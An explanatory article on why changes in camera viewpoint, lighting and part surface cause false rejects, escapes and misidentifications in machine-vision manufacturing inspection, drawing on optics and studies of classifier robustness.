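# How changes in viewpoint and lighting cause computer-vision errors in manufacturing inspection

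## What does a vision inspection system do, and what counts as a failure?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts, usually as they move along a production line. An inspection station photographs each part, uses the photograph to check that it is the right part and has no defects, and removes it from the line if it fails either check. Manufacturers inspect circuit boards, medicine vials, battery electrodes and woven cloth this way. Because the result depends on the photograph alone, a fading lamp or a slipped camera bracket may change the result even though the part is the same.

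### The path of a part through the station

A part arrives on a conveyor, on a turntable or in a robot's gripper. A sensor, often one that detects when the part interrupts a light beam, triggers the camera. A fixture holds the part in a known position so that the same feature falls on roughly the same pixels every time. A lamp lights the surface from a chosen angle, and a lens projects an image of the surface onto the camera's sensor. A program, which in newer stations is a trained model, then turns the image into a category or a score. If it produces a score, the station rejects the part when the score is above a set threshold. A controller opens the reject gate or lets the part go on.

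Software cannot recover a defect that the camera failed to record. *Designing Effective Traditional and Deep Learning-Based Inspection Systems for Machine Vision Applications* (Vision Systems Design, 2021), by the systems integrator David Dechow and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, recommends at least five pixels across the smallest defect the station has to find. A person can turn a part over and tilt it to the light, but a static camera cannot capture a similar range of views, so the article advises keeping angle, lighting and background as constant as possible. It is a trade article based on practice rather than measurements.

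*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a working station of this kind on a pharmaceutical line, where it inspects strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. The machine grips a strip from the conveyor, carries it into a carousel and photographs it through a telecentric lens, which reduces geometric distortion. The software takes three frames and cuts each into 20 patches, four per vial, for a total of 60 patches per strip. A model trained only on good strips scores how far each patch departs from the normal appearance, and each of the four vial regions has its own threshold. All of this has to fit into the 500 milliseconds between acquisitions. If any patch's score exceeds its threshold, the machine rejects the whole strip.

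Ferrari and colleagues chose that last rule to keep bad vials from passing, accepting that it rejects more good strips. For example, if every good patch had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding its threshold, independently of the others, about 6% of good strips would fail.

### Three tasks, and two ways of doing them

Identification determines which part is in front of the camera. A car plant may use it to tell a left-hand bracket from a right-hand one that differs by a single hole.

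Defect classification sorts parts among faults that engineers have already named. In *LIBAD*, Sui, Lichau and colleagues (2026) collected 744 samples from production lines for lithium-ion battery electrodes. The lines' process engineers assigned the defective samples to eleven categories, including wrinkling, pinhole, scratch and crack. A classifier for these lines would need labelled images of each category.

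Anomaly detection does not need a list of known faults. An anomaly detector is a model fitted only to images of good parts, and it scores how far a new image differs from them. The vial station uses one. The approach suits factories because good parts are plentiful and defective ones are scarce. *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls the search for known faults "closed-set" detection and the search for unforeseen ones "open-set" detection, and describes a shift in research towards open-set detection. Anomaly detectors are weaker on assembly faults, because a missing clip removes something normal from the image instead of adding something abnormal, as a scratch does. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study by engineers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, argues that a model cannot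 detect the absence without some representation of the general context.

Any of these jobs can run on hand-written rules or on a learned model. In a rule-based system, an engineer writes a test, such as measuring the gap between two edges or counting the dark pixels where a screw head should be, and the system rejects the part if the result is outside the tolerance. According to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Deep learning plus machine vision*, such systems work well for tasks such as checking whether a component is present or measuring the distance between two objects, and they can check hundreds or even thousands of parts a minute. Template matching, which compares the image with a stored picture of a good part, is also rule-based. Cheng and colleagues note that it needs a precisely controlled imaging environment and is sensitive to changes in lighting, orientation and shape.

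In a learned system, the engineer supplies example images, and training produces the inspection test from them. According to Vision Systems Design's *Practical Machine Vision*, the most common form in industry is supervised learning, in which people label the images before training. Many installations combine rules with learned models. For example, a rule may locate the part and a learned model may then judge its surface.

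Yadav (2026) argues in *Reducing False Rejects Without Adding Line Complexity* that a model which has learned the ordinary variation among good parts is less likely to reject one for a minor shift in light or position. Yadav works for SwitchOn, which sells such systems, and offers no measurements. A reader commented under the article that an unforeseen reflection would still put the images outside the training data, whichever kind of system the factory had bought. The objection seems logically sound, but only measurement can show how large the effect is.

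### Escapes, false rejects and the threshold

An escape is a defective or wrong part that the inspection passes as good. A false reject is a good part that the inspection rejects.

An inspection station gives each part a score S and rejects the part when S exceeds a threshold t. In the notation of *Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026), the false-positive rate is P(S > t | good) and the true-positive rate is P(S > t | defective). On a production line, the false-positive rate is the false-reject rate, and the escape rate is one minus the true-positive rate. With a higher threshold, the station rejects fewer good parts but lets more defective ones through, and a lower threshold does the reverse.

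The choice of t can greatly change how many good images a model flags. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) first derives a threshold of 0.0189 from good samples alone, set so that the model flags about 1% of them. Its reported results instead use 0.00245, at which the same model flagged 49.3% of the good images and all 20 defective ones. The developers chose this lower threshold using those same images, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well the model would find defects in new cloth.

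Researchers mostly compare models by image AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random defective image scores higher than a random good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold t varies over its whole range.

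A second figure, AU-PRO, applies to models that also mark where a defect lies. It measures how fully the model marks each defect region while marking few good pixels. Each region counts equally, so a small scratch matters as much as a large stain. AU-PRO is the area under a curve, calculated only up to a chosen limit on the share of good pixels marked. Baitieva and colleagues use a limit of 30%. A subscript shows the limit, so AU-PRO₀.₀₅ has a limit of 5%.

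Neither figure determines the error rates at the threshold a factory uses. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. In an invented example, good parts score between 0.1 and 0.3, defective parts score between 0.5 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. The AUROC is 100% and the station makes no errors. If a brighter lamp then adds 0.2 to every score, every defective part still scores higher than every good one, so the AUROC stays at 100%. But good parts now score between 0.3 and 0.5, and the station rejects those above 0.4. Zhang and Du make the related point that an AUROC of 100% can occur with a wide gap between good and defective scores or with a gap so narrow that hardly any threshold separates them.

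Measurements on stored images from real production support this. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, set thresholds, each from 150 good images, aiming for a false-reject rate of at most 10%. On one type of image, one detector reached a mean AUROC of 97.4%. At its threshold, it rejected 6.8% of good images and caught 70.7% of small point defects. When Deng divided the good images differently between training, calibration and testing, the catch rate ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%, while the AUROC changed by about 0.6 percentage points. The two measures are not fully comparable, because the AUROC covers all defect types and the catch rate covers only point defects, but that difference does not explain the variation in catch rate between divisions.

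On battery electrodes, the best method that Sui and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 86.7%. With the threshold set low enough to catch 95% of the defects, it also flagged 54.3% of the good samples, a rate they judge too high for direct deployment.

The choice of metric can even change which model ranks higher. Baitieva and colleagues report the share of good parts that a model passes when the threshold lets 2% of defective parts escape. On VAD, a set of 5,000 images with real production defects, PatchCore had a higher AUROC than MSFlow (88.0% against 84.4%) but passed fewer good parts under that condition (16.5% against 26.6%). A plant that chose between them by AUROC would therefore have rejected more good parts.

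Setting a threshold with confidence also takes many good parts. Deng calculates that it takes at least 299 independent good images to claim with 95% confidence that false rejects stay at or below 1%, assuming nothing about the shape of the score distribution. If the threshold is set at the highest of the 299 scores, it is too low only if none of those scores is in the top 1% of good scores. The probability of that is 0.99 to the power 299, just under 5%.

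Deng's guarantee holds while the good images keep coming from the same distribution. It no longer applies under distribution shift, when the images a model is given in use differ from those it was trained or calibrated on. Images drawn from the same range of conditions as the training images are in-distribution. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced MVTec AD 2, a public test set that deliberately includes such shifts, after the leading models had come within a percentage point of each other on older sets. *SuperAD* (2025) describes at least four lighting conditions for each scene: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources.

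### What the errors add up to on a line

In this invented example, a station inspects 10,000 parts on an ordinary day, 50 of which are defective. It catches 48 of the defective parts and falsely rejects 2% of the 9,950 good ones. The table compares these results with two examples of how a lighting change could make them worse.

| Invented batch of 10,000 parts | Ordinary light | More false rejects | More escapes |
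|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts caught | 48 | 48 | 30 |
| Escapes | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| False rejects | 199 | 995 | 199 |
| All rejected parts | 247 | 1,043 | 229 |
| Share of rejected parts that are good | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Parts judged correctly | 98.0% | 90.0% | 97.8% |

On the ordinary day there are 2 escapes and 199 false rejects, so 199 of the 247 rejected parts are good. This doesn't mean the model is bad. Good parts outnumber defective ones by 199 to 1, so falsely rejecting just 2% of them produces more rejects than the 48 defects the station catches. This imbalance also makes overall accuracy a poor guide, because a station that passed every part would be 99.5% accurate and still miss all 50 defects. If a change in lighting raises the false-reject rate to 10%, the station rejects 995 good parts.

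The two errors have different consequences. A false reject takes up an operator's time for a second look, or wastes a good part if nobody checks it. Yadav describes operators pulling, reviewing and often clearing such parts, and Siemens, which sells a remedy, reports that false calls on circuit-board inspection machines delay production. An escape goes on to the next assembly step or to the customer, and the harm depends on what the part does there. A defective electrode can compromise the safety of a battery, and a contaminated vial can harm a patient. Baitieva and colleagues state as a general rule that passing a defective part costs significantly more than rejecting a good one.

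The right threshold depends on how much more an escape costs than a false reject. Suppose an engineer could catch the invented station's last two defects by lowering the threshold, but this would raise the false-reject rate from 2% to 10%. The factory would reject 796 more good parts to prevent two escapes, which is worthwhile only if one escape costs more than 398 false rejects. An escape may well cost that much if the product is an injectable medicine, but is very unlikely to if the defect is a faint mark on a bottle cap.

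The errors also differ in how quickly people notice them. When false rejects jump from 199 to 995, the reject bin overflows within a shift. A slower rise is easier to miss, especially where the factory scraps rejects without review. Semiconductor Engineering's *Metrology's Growing Role In Reducing False Defects* describes how good dies that fail their tests are scrapped, often without anyone noticing the mistake, because a false failure looks identical to a real one.

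Escapes leave no trace at the station. In the last column of the table they rise tenfold, yet the number of rejected parts falls from 247 to 229, which a production manager could mistake for an improvement. The daily count of false rejects varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 14, so a fall of 18 would attract little attention. The 20 defective parts are now among 9,771 that the station has passed. An inspector who re-examined 100 of those at random would have about a 19% chance of finding even one. Without re-examination, the defects are first discovered at a later assembly step or by a customer. The inspection team may also be unaware of the cause. Dechow and Ng give the example of engineers who switch a screw to a cheaper alloy. The screw works as before, but its appearance may change, and the owner of the vision system may never hear of the switch.

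## How do small changes in light, viewpoint or surface alter the image of a part?

The value of a pixel depends on how much light reaches the part, what share of it the surface reflects towards the lens, and how much of that the sensor collects. A change in the lighting, the camera's position relative to the part, or the part's surface can therefore alter the image. Textbook optics predicts the size of many such changes for idealised surfaces. Real parts approximate these surfaces, so calculated figures are only a guide to what may happen on a production line.

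### Matte and shiny surfaces

A matte surface, such as paper or flat paint, scatters light almost equally in all directions. It looks equally bright wherever the camera is, but its brightness depends on the angle of the light. The draft textbook chapter *Light and physics* explains this relationship, known as Lambert's cosine law, using a beam of width w. If the beam hits the surface head-on, it lights a patch of width w. If it arrives at an angle θ from the normal, the line perpendicular to the surface, it spreads over a width of w/cos θ, so each point receives cos θ times as much light as it would head-on.

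The brightness of a flat matte surface under a distant lamp is proportional to the cosine of the lamp's angle from the perpendicular. Moving the lamp from 60 to 65 degrees lowers the cosine from 0.50 to 0.42, which darkens the surface by about 15%. The same five-degree shift darkens it by only 0.4% when the lamp starts directly overhead, but by half when the lamp moves from 80 to 85 degrees. A slipped lamp bracket therefore changes the brightness most when the light arrives at a shallow angle. Light from a small lamp also weakens with the square of the distance, so moving the lamp from 300 mm to 315 mm away reduces the light on the surface by about 9%.

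Shiny surfaces also produce specular (mirror-like) reflection, in which light leaves at the same angle to the surface normal as it arrived, but on the other side. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Light and Reflectance Models* give the direction of the reflected ray as M = −L + 2N(N·L), where L points towards the lamp and N along the normal, both with length 1. If the part tilts 2 degrees towards the lamp, N turns by 2 degrees and the reflected ray turns by 4. At a distance of 500 mm, that moves the ray by 500 × tan 4°, or about 35 mm.

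A lens with a 16 mm focal length, set to f/1.4, has an opening only about 11 mm across, so tilting a metal part by 2 degrees can move the reflection of a small lamp completely into or out of the lens. The same patch of metal may then be white in one image and almost black in the next, even though neither the lamp nor the camera has moved.

Most materials combine a matte base with some shine. On curved, turbine-like shapes, the highlight slides along the surface as the light or viewpoint changes, rather than disappearing. *Efficiency-Aware Computational Intelligence for Resource-Constrained Manufacturing Toward Edge-Ready Deployment* (2025) describes how reflections on semi-specular blades can cover a defect, which can cause an escape, or produce marks that look like a defect, which can cause a false reject.

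### Perspective, hidden features and focus

With an ordinary lens, an object's size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If a surface 500 mm from the camera moves 5 mm closer, it appears 500/495 times as large, an increase of about 1%. A program measuring a 100 mm bracket would then get about 101 mm and might reject a good part. A telecentric lens, such as the one on the vial line, largely avoids this error.

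Perspective also shifts raised features relative to the surface around them. If the camera moves 10 mm sideways, the top of a 5 mm tall stud appears to move about 0.1 mm relative to its base. A program can shift the whole image to realign the base, but the top of the stud will still be out of place.

A tilted surface looks compressed in one direction, an effect called foreshortening. Its apparent length in that direction shrinks with the cosine of the tilt, so a round hole looks like an ellipse whose short axis is 98.5% of the long axis at 10 degrees and 87% at 30 degrees. A scratch five pixels wide, the minimum that Dechow and Ng recommend, can shrink to two or three pixels at 60 degrees.

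Tilt can also hide a feature altogether, which is called occlusion. In a hole 5 mm wide and 20 mm deep, the near rim hides the whole bottom once the view is more than about 14 degrees off the hole's axis.

A part that sits too high may also be out of focus. If a lens with an 11 mm opening is focused at 500 mm, each point on a surface 5 mm nearer spreads across about 0.11 mm in the image, measured at the scale of the part, which is enough to blur a fine scratch. Setting the lens to f/8 reduces the opening to 2 mm and the blur to 0.02 mm, but admits only about 3% as much light. The station then needs a brighter lamp, a longer exposure or more electronic amplification. *Photography and camera 101*, from the same draft textbook, explains that more amplification makes noise more visible and longer exposures blur moving objects. A part travelling at 500 mm per second moves 0.5 mm during a one-millisecond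 exposure.

### Exposure, daylight and lamp colour

The exposure is the light falling on the sensor multiplied by the time the sensor collects it. The camera turns this into a number, often between 0 and 255. Any point too bright for this range gets the highest number, which is called saturation.

Suppose a good surface has a pixel value of 200 and a faint scratch has a value of 180. The lamp ages and loses 30% of its output, so the values fall to 140 and 126. The scratch is still 90% as bright as its surroundings. A technician restores the original values by lengthening the exposure, and a colleague later fits a new lamp without shortening the exposure again. The values would now be 286 and 257, but the camera's maximum is 255, so it records 255 for both and the scratch disappears. Too little light can also hide the scratch, because at a hundredth of the original exposure both values round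 to 2.

In *Complex-Object Visual Inspection via Multiple Lighting Configurations*, Aghaei, Bustreo and colleagues (2020) photographed each defect twelve times with one camera, using four lamp arrangements and three flash lengths. One defect was visible in every image except those taken with the central lamp at medium and high exposure. They do not give a cause, but saturation would produce this pattern.

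Daylight adds to pixel values rather than scaling them, which lowers contrast. If a scratch has a value of 96 against a background of 120 under the station's lamp, and daylight adds 60 to both, the values become 156 and 180. The scratch was 80% as bright as its surroundings and is now 87% as bright, so it is harder to find. *Improving Industrial Quality Control*, a study of painted heating devices, left the room lighting uncontrolled to imitate a factory. Ambient light lowered the contrast enough to make one scratch hard to locate at first sight. The system still made the scratch visible by processing images that contained sinusoidal patterns.

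The colour of the lamp affects the image because the light leaving a surface is, at each wavelength, the lamp's output multiplied by the surface's reflectance. A white lamp with a colour temperature of about 3,000 kelvin is orange-tinged, and one of 6,500 kelvin is bluish. If a factory replaces the first with the second, blue values rise relative to red ones throughout the image, and a program that separates cream caps from white ones may confuse them. Because a colour camera reduces a whole spectrum to three numbers, two pigments can also match under one lamp and differ under another.

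### Why a scratch shows in one light and not in another

Engineers position the lamp to make particular features stand out. The table describes three common arrangements for a smooth, shiny, opaque part.

| Lighting | Path of the light | Good surface | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright field | Reflects from the surface into the lens | Bright | Dark, because it scatters light away from the lens |
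| Dark field | Arrives at a low angle and reflects past the lens | Dark | Bright, where an edge sends light into the lens |
| Back light | Comes from behind the part | Black silhouette | Invisible, unless it changes the outline |

The sides of a scratch act as small tilted mirrors, so they reflect light in a different direction from the surrounding surface. Machine Vision Direct's *Illumination techniques*, a guide on a vendor's site, shows a scratched mirror under dark-field lighting. The scratch stands out because the rest of the mirror reflects the lamp's light away from the camera.

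Dark field does not reveal every fine mark. In *Machine Vision-Based Fatigue Crack Propagation System*, Gebauer, Šofer and colleagues (2022) photographed one fatigue crack in train-wheel steel under several lights. The crack was unnoticeable in ambient light and invisible in dark field, which they attribute to its low profile. It was faint under a direct ring light and clear under a powerful spotlight.

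The direction of the light matters as well as its height. Light that travels along a scratch barely strikes its sides, so a scratch that is bright under a lamp on one side may vanish if the part arrives rotated by 90 degrees. A ring light reduces this problem by lighting the part from all around. *Lighting the Way for Machine Vision and Deep Learning System Success* (Kinney, 2025) shows a gear whose teeth are clear under a dark-field ring but lack contrast under straight dark-field lamps. Kinney works for Smart Vision Lights, which sells such equipment, but the photographs are consistent with the optics.

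A light that suits one kind of defect can work poorly for another. According to *LCFC-Laptop*, a dataset of defects on laptop surfaces, high-angle light suits particles and stains, while low-angle light suits scratches and collision marks. Kinney notes that a back light works well for measuring a tool's diameter but is "virtually unusable" for finding defects on its surface. Back light passes through transparent parts, and *Dual-Modal Illumination System for Defect Detection of Aircraft Glass Canopies* describes it as good at showing internal defects but less sensitive to surface ones.

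More contrast can also cause more false rejects. Quality Magazine's *The Hough Transform in Machine Vision* points out that a low-angle ring light that brightens the edges of scratches on plastic also brightens dust.

Very fine scratches may need patterned light to be visible. *A novel direct structured-light inspection technique for contaminant and defect detection* (2020) tested a glass plate with ten scratches, each 2 micrometres deep and 5 to 50 micrometres wide. The scratches were almost invisible under uniform light but visible under a projected black-and-white pattern.

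### When the part itself changes

A change in a part's surface can alter its image even if the lamp and camera don't move. The fine structure of a surface largely determines how it reflects light, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on machine vision. If a new supplier gives a part a smoother polish, reflected light spreads less, and highlights become smaller and brighter. A rougher finish spreads the light more widely, so under dark-field lighting more light from the undamaged surface reaches the lens and a bright scratch stands out less.

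An oil film fills in fine roughness and adds a smooth layer on top, so a dull part can start to produce glare. The edge of the film may also look like a stain.

A new batch of plastic may be a slightly different colour. If its pigment reflects 10% less light, the pixel values fall as they would if the lamp lost 10% of its output. A technician who sees only the darker image cannot tell which change caused it. If the pigment is the cause, turning up the lamp would restore the plastic's brightness in the image but make a white label on the same part too bright.

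Gebauer and colleagues needed a laboratory specimen with the same colour, reflectivity and roughness as the real train wheel before they could design their program. Aghaei and colleagues inspected a product that came in custom finishes, and one example could be shiny and curved while another was dull and angular. Neither study measured how many errors a new finish causes in an inspection station set up for the old one.

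### Altered images and lost defects

Some changes alter the image but leave the defect in it. The ageing lamp turned brightness values of 200 and 180 into 140 and 126, and dividing by 0.7 would have restored them, apart from rounding and noise. A program can also undo a small shift or a 1% enlargement. A model could learn to ignore such changes if its training images included enough examples of them.

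Other changes remove the defect from the image. Once the good surface and the scratch both have a pixel value of 255, the image matches that of a good part, and no software can recover the difference. The same is true when a rim hides the bottom of a hole or glare covers a crack. If good and defective parts produce the same distribution of images, their defect scores S satisfy P(S > t | good) = P(S > t | defective) for every threshold t. To catch 95% of these defects, the station would have to reject 95% of good parts. More training cannot change this, but a photograph from a different angle or under a different light might. Blur and noise often hide fine scratches but leave large dents visible.

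In Quality Magazine, Kinney describes a small test by a company that sells lamps. It suggests that poor lighting can reduce a model's accuracy even when the model was trained on poorly lit images. One network learned to find scratches and dents from 70 images taken in good lighting and reached 95.71% accuracy, while another learned from 70 images taken in bad lighting and reached 82.86%. These percentages correspond to 67 and 58 correct answers out of 70, the size of each training set, so the networks may have been tested on their training images.

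Aghaei and colleagues provide stronger evidence, from 5,071 defective regions. They measured average precision, which summarises how many defects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. Detectors trained and tested under a single lamp arrangement scored between 25.5% and 34.7%, depending on the arrangement. A detector trained on a similar number of images from all four arrangements scored between 31.8% and 34.5%. When trained on the full set, which was four times as large, it scored about 52% under each arrangement. A model could therefore learn to overcome much of the initial difference between the arrangements.

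The detector still missed defects that were not fairly visible under any of the lights, although people labelling the images had found 99.2% of defects in at least one of the twelve photographs. A station with one fixed light and one exposure takes only one of those photographs. In *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay*, Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also judged only about 75% of their images of defects to be detectable.

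Defects that vanish in some photographs also make accuracy harder to measure. Aghaei and colleagues marked each defect in one photograph and copied the mark to the other eleven, including any where the defect could not be seen. Their scores therefore include some misses that no detector could have avoided.

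## Why can a network misidentify a part after a slight change of view or light?

A trained network may mistake a bracket for a different part if the bracket arrives tilted by 2 degrees or under a slightly dimmer lamp. Its holes, edges and outline remain in the image, only slightly moved or darkened, and a person would still recognise it. The network can make this error because it uses all the pixels to compute a score for each part it has learned, then outputs the part with the highest score.

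In a hypothetical example, a network scores an image of a left-hand bracket 5.1 for "left-hand" and 4.7 for "right-hand", so it identifies the part correctly by a margin of 0.4. A slight change in the image changes this margin by roughly the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change multiplied by the margin's sensitivity to that pixel. A 2-degree tilt alters thousands of pixels along edges and highlights. Their effects may cancel out, but if they add up to more than 0.4 in favour of "right-hand", the network misidentifies the bracket, even though no single pixel may have changed enough for a person to notice.

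The decision boundary between the two parts is the set of images for which their scores are equal. The network learns this boundary from its training images, so the boundary is likely to be misplaced where those images were few. A view that training never covered can therefore cause errors, but experiments with rendered objects show that errors also occur within the range that training did cover.

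### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) showed how much the image classifiers of that time depended on familiar views. They rendered 30 three-dimensional models of vehicles and street objects and tested the images on Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network correctly labelled 83% of the renderings from common viewpoints. When the objects had random positions and angles, it correctly labelled 3.09% of the renderings for the median object. Many of those random views show a vehicle upside down or far away, which photographers rarely record.

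Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses the network labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically 8 to 10 degrees for a rotation, 2 pixels for a sideways shift, and 5.4% for the area the object took up in the image. A loosely held part can easily move that much. However, the network labelled only a small minority of poses correctly, so many of the starting poses were probably close to ones it got wrong.

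Training on the misleading poses helped only with the objects used in training. It cut the error rate of AlexNet, an older classifier, from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of the same 30 objects. On seven other objects from the same categories, the error rate was still 89.2%. Such training could help factories, which usually inspect the same parts every day, but a redesigned part may need its own images from many angles.

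### Errors within the training range

*Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) ruled out the explanation that the network had not been trained on such views. The team rendered about 0.5 million images of objects in 11 categories, with 40 models per category and 1,000 images per model. Ten numbers described the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faced, three for which way was up, and one for its field of view. Each scene had one to four lamps, each described by eleven numbers covering its position, direction, size and colour.

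The researchers drew all these settings uniformly from fixed ranges and used the same ranges for the test images, which were therefore in-distribution. Every object had the same material and a constant background, so the network could not use either to identify an object's category.

The networks still made many mistakes. ResNet18 was correct on 75% of ordinary test images and ViT on 58%. ResNet18 is a convolutional network, which builds its description of an image from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates each patch to the others. The errors were spread across the whole range of camera positions with no clear pattern, so an engineer could not have avoided them by ruling out a few angles.

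Madan and colleagues then looked for errors close to images that a network had labelled correctly. Their method, CMA-Search, works as follows when it varies the camera:

1. It takes the camera settings of a correctly labelled image as the centre of the search.
2. It draws a batch of new settings at random from a bell-shaped distribution around that centre.
3. It renders an image for each new setting and gives the images to the network.
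4. If the network mislabels any of the images, the search has succeeded and stops.
5. Otherwise, it ranks the images by the probability the network gave to the correct category. It moves and reshapes the distribution towards the settings with the lowest probabilities, then draws another batch. It gives up after 15 rounds.

The search for lighting errors changes the lamp settings in the same way. Both searches stay within the ranges used for training and add no artificial noise, so the mislabelled images are ordinary renderings of the object.

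The table gives results for seven networks. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks are convolutional designs intended to give the same answer when an object moves sideways in the image. DeiT is a transformer designed to learn from less data.

| Network | Correct on ordinary test images | Camera search found an error | Mean camera change | Light search found an error | Mean light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
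| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Shift-invariant | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

For 71% of the images that ResNet18 labelled correctly, the camera search found a nearby error, after a mean change of 1.83% in the camera's position. The light search found one for 42%, after a mean change of 6.52% in the lighting. Each rate comes from 20 starting images, with ten repeats, so differences of a few percentage points between networks mean little.

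The percentages of change are shares of the whole range of settings, and each coordinate of the camera's position could lie between −8 and 8 units. If 1.83% refers to that range, it is about 0.3 units. The camera was on average 4.25 units from the centre of the scene, so for a camera 500 mm from a part, the equivalent movement is about 34 mm, or 4 degrees around the part. A person could ignore a movement that small, but it is more than a slightly loose bracket would usually produce.

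The two networks designed to tolerate sideways shifts made fewer errors at nearby viewpoints but were still quite vulnerable to them. When a camera moves, near and far features shift by different amounts in the image, as with the raised stud in the optical examples above. Tolerance of a uniform shift doesn't cover that.

Slight changes of view or light also caused errors on more images in the networks with lower ordinary accuracy. For the transformers, which were 58% to 64% accurate, such a change could cause an error on about 85% of images. For the two shift-tolerant networks, which were 80% to 82% accurate, it could do so on about half. This suggests that the result partly reflects how poorly the networks had learned the task. A network that mislabels a quarter of all images is bound to mislabel many that differ only slightly from ones it gets right, and a factory would not install a system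 that inaccurate. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a network that identifies 99.9% of parts correctly.

### Why nearby errors can survive training

Madan and colleagues argue that errors inside the training range occur because the decision boundary is slightly misplaced. In this explanation, the network's scores are smooth, but the boundary is off because training contained almost no images near the true one. They also considered whether the scores might be erratic, with isolated wrong answers scattered among correct ones. In that case, training methods that favour smoother functions should help.

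One test used artificial data with a known boundary between two classes. Each data point was a list of numbers, all between −10 and 10 in one class and all between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single number was enough to tell the classes apart. Networks trained on these data classified more than 99% of random test points correctly. Yet a search method called CMA-Search found an error near practically every correctly classified point unless the training set was very large.

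A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose each point has 100 numbers, and a network learns to put a point in the lower class if the average of its numbers is below 3. For random points of that class, the average is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.58. An average of 3 is more than five standard deviations above that, so a random test almost never finds a mistake. But a point whose numbers are all 5 also belongs to the lower class, and the rule puts it in the upper one. Such points are so rare in the training data that training doesn't correct the rule, but a search that keeps raising the average soon reaches one.

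Madan and colleagues plotted their networks' answers along the search direction and found the errors in one continuous region next to the class boundary. This pattern fits a misplaced boundary better than it fits isolated, scattered errors.

Adding the errors to the training set did not help. Using data with 100 numbers per point, the researchers retrained a network on 100,000 ordinary points plus 20,000 errors from an earlier search, but a new search still found an error near every correct point. The errors came from the same distribution as the ordinary points, so adding them just made the training set slightly larger. Only far more data helped. The amount required rose almost a hundredfold when the data went from 20 to 100 numbers per point, and with 500 numbers per point even 10 million training points were not enough.

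In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, retraining reduced errors on known objects to 6.7%. This is compatible with the result from Madan and colleagues, because the first study measured errors on random poses, while the second searched for any error that remained. Retraining can greatly reduce how often a random view causes a mistake and still leave some mistake near every image.

A network begins training with random values for its internal weights, and these also affected how often the search succeeded. Madan and colleagues took one network that had withstood most searches and trained others like it. The search succeeded near 8% of points when the new networks had the same starting weights but newly drawn data, and near 99% when they had the same data but different starting weights. If this also holds for images, networks at two stations could be trained on identical photographs and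 still respond very differently to a moved camera, so testing one would not show how the other responds.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker for images than for lists of numbers. Madan and colleagues could not make the same plots for their rendered objects because the true boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define. They also ran the retraining test only on the artificial data. Their image results are consistent with a misplaced boundary but do not rule out other causes.

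### Worst-case errors and ordinary drift

The search tries many settings and keeps moving towards those that lower the probability of the correct answer, whereas a camera bracket slips in whatever direction its screws allow. A search success rate of 71% therefore does not mean that 71% of small camera movements cause an error.

The chance that one random camera movement causes an error can be much lower than the chance that a deliberate search finds one. Suppose that 2% of the small camera movements around a certain view would lead to a wrong answer. If the camera's bracket slips once at random, the chance of an error is 2%. Someone who tried 150 random movements would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance of finding none is 0.98^150, or about 5%. A search that used the results of each batch to choose the next movements would need fewer attempts.

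Neither number reflects how long drift lasts on a production line. After the camera's bracket slips, the camera photographs every part from the new position until somebody corrects it. If the network confuses two parts when viewing them from that position, the station may repeat the same mistake for the rest of the shift. An average error of 2% over all possible movements can therefore mean no errors at one station and repeated errors at another.

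A factory fixture holds the part to within a few degrees, so the network has to learn a much smaller range of views than in the rendered experiment. Other factory conditions make the task harder. Madan and colleagues rendered every object in the same material, while a network in a factory may have to distinguish parts made of polished, painted and oily metal. The experiment's 11 object categories also differed more from one another than two versions of a bracket do.

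### Parts that look alike

*Towards Sim-to-Real Industrial Parts Classification with Synthetic Dataset* (Zhu, Bilal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a factory could train an identification system before the parts physically exist, using only images rendered from computer-aided design (CAD) models. Its dataset, SIP-17, provides 1,200 rendered training images for each category. The researchers tested networks on real parts from the truck maker Scania.

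The renderings showed the parts from all around and under six light directions, with random backgrounds, light colours, blur and noise. Every part had the same reflectivity and roughness settings. The tests used real photographs, so the errors reflect every difference between renderings and photographs, including surface finish, not just light and viewpoint. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (Tao and Choi, 2026), a review of transfer from simulated to real images, notes that CAD models may leave out wear, surface finish and production tolerances.

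ConvNeXt, the best of five networks, correctly identified 83.2% of 566 photographs of 15 loose parts. The errors were concentrated in a few parts. When Zhu and colleagues trained it only on the five parts from one cab-assembly station, it recognised 98.1% of the plugs but only 37.5% of the hooks, which it often labelled as plugs.

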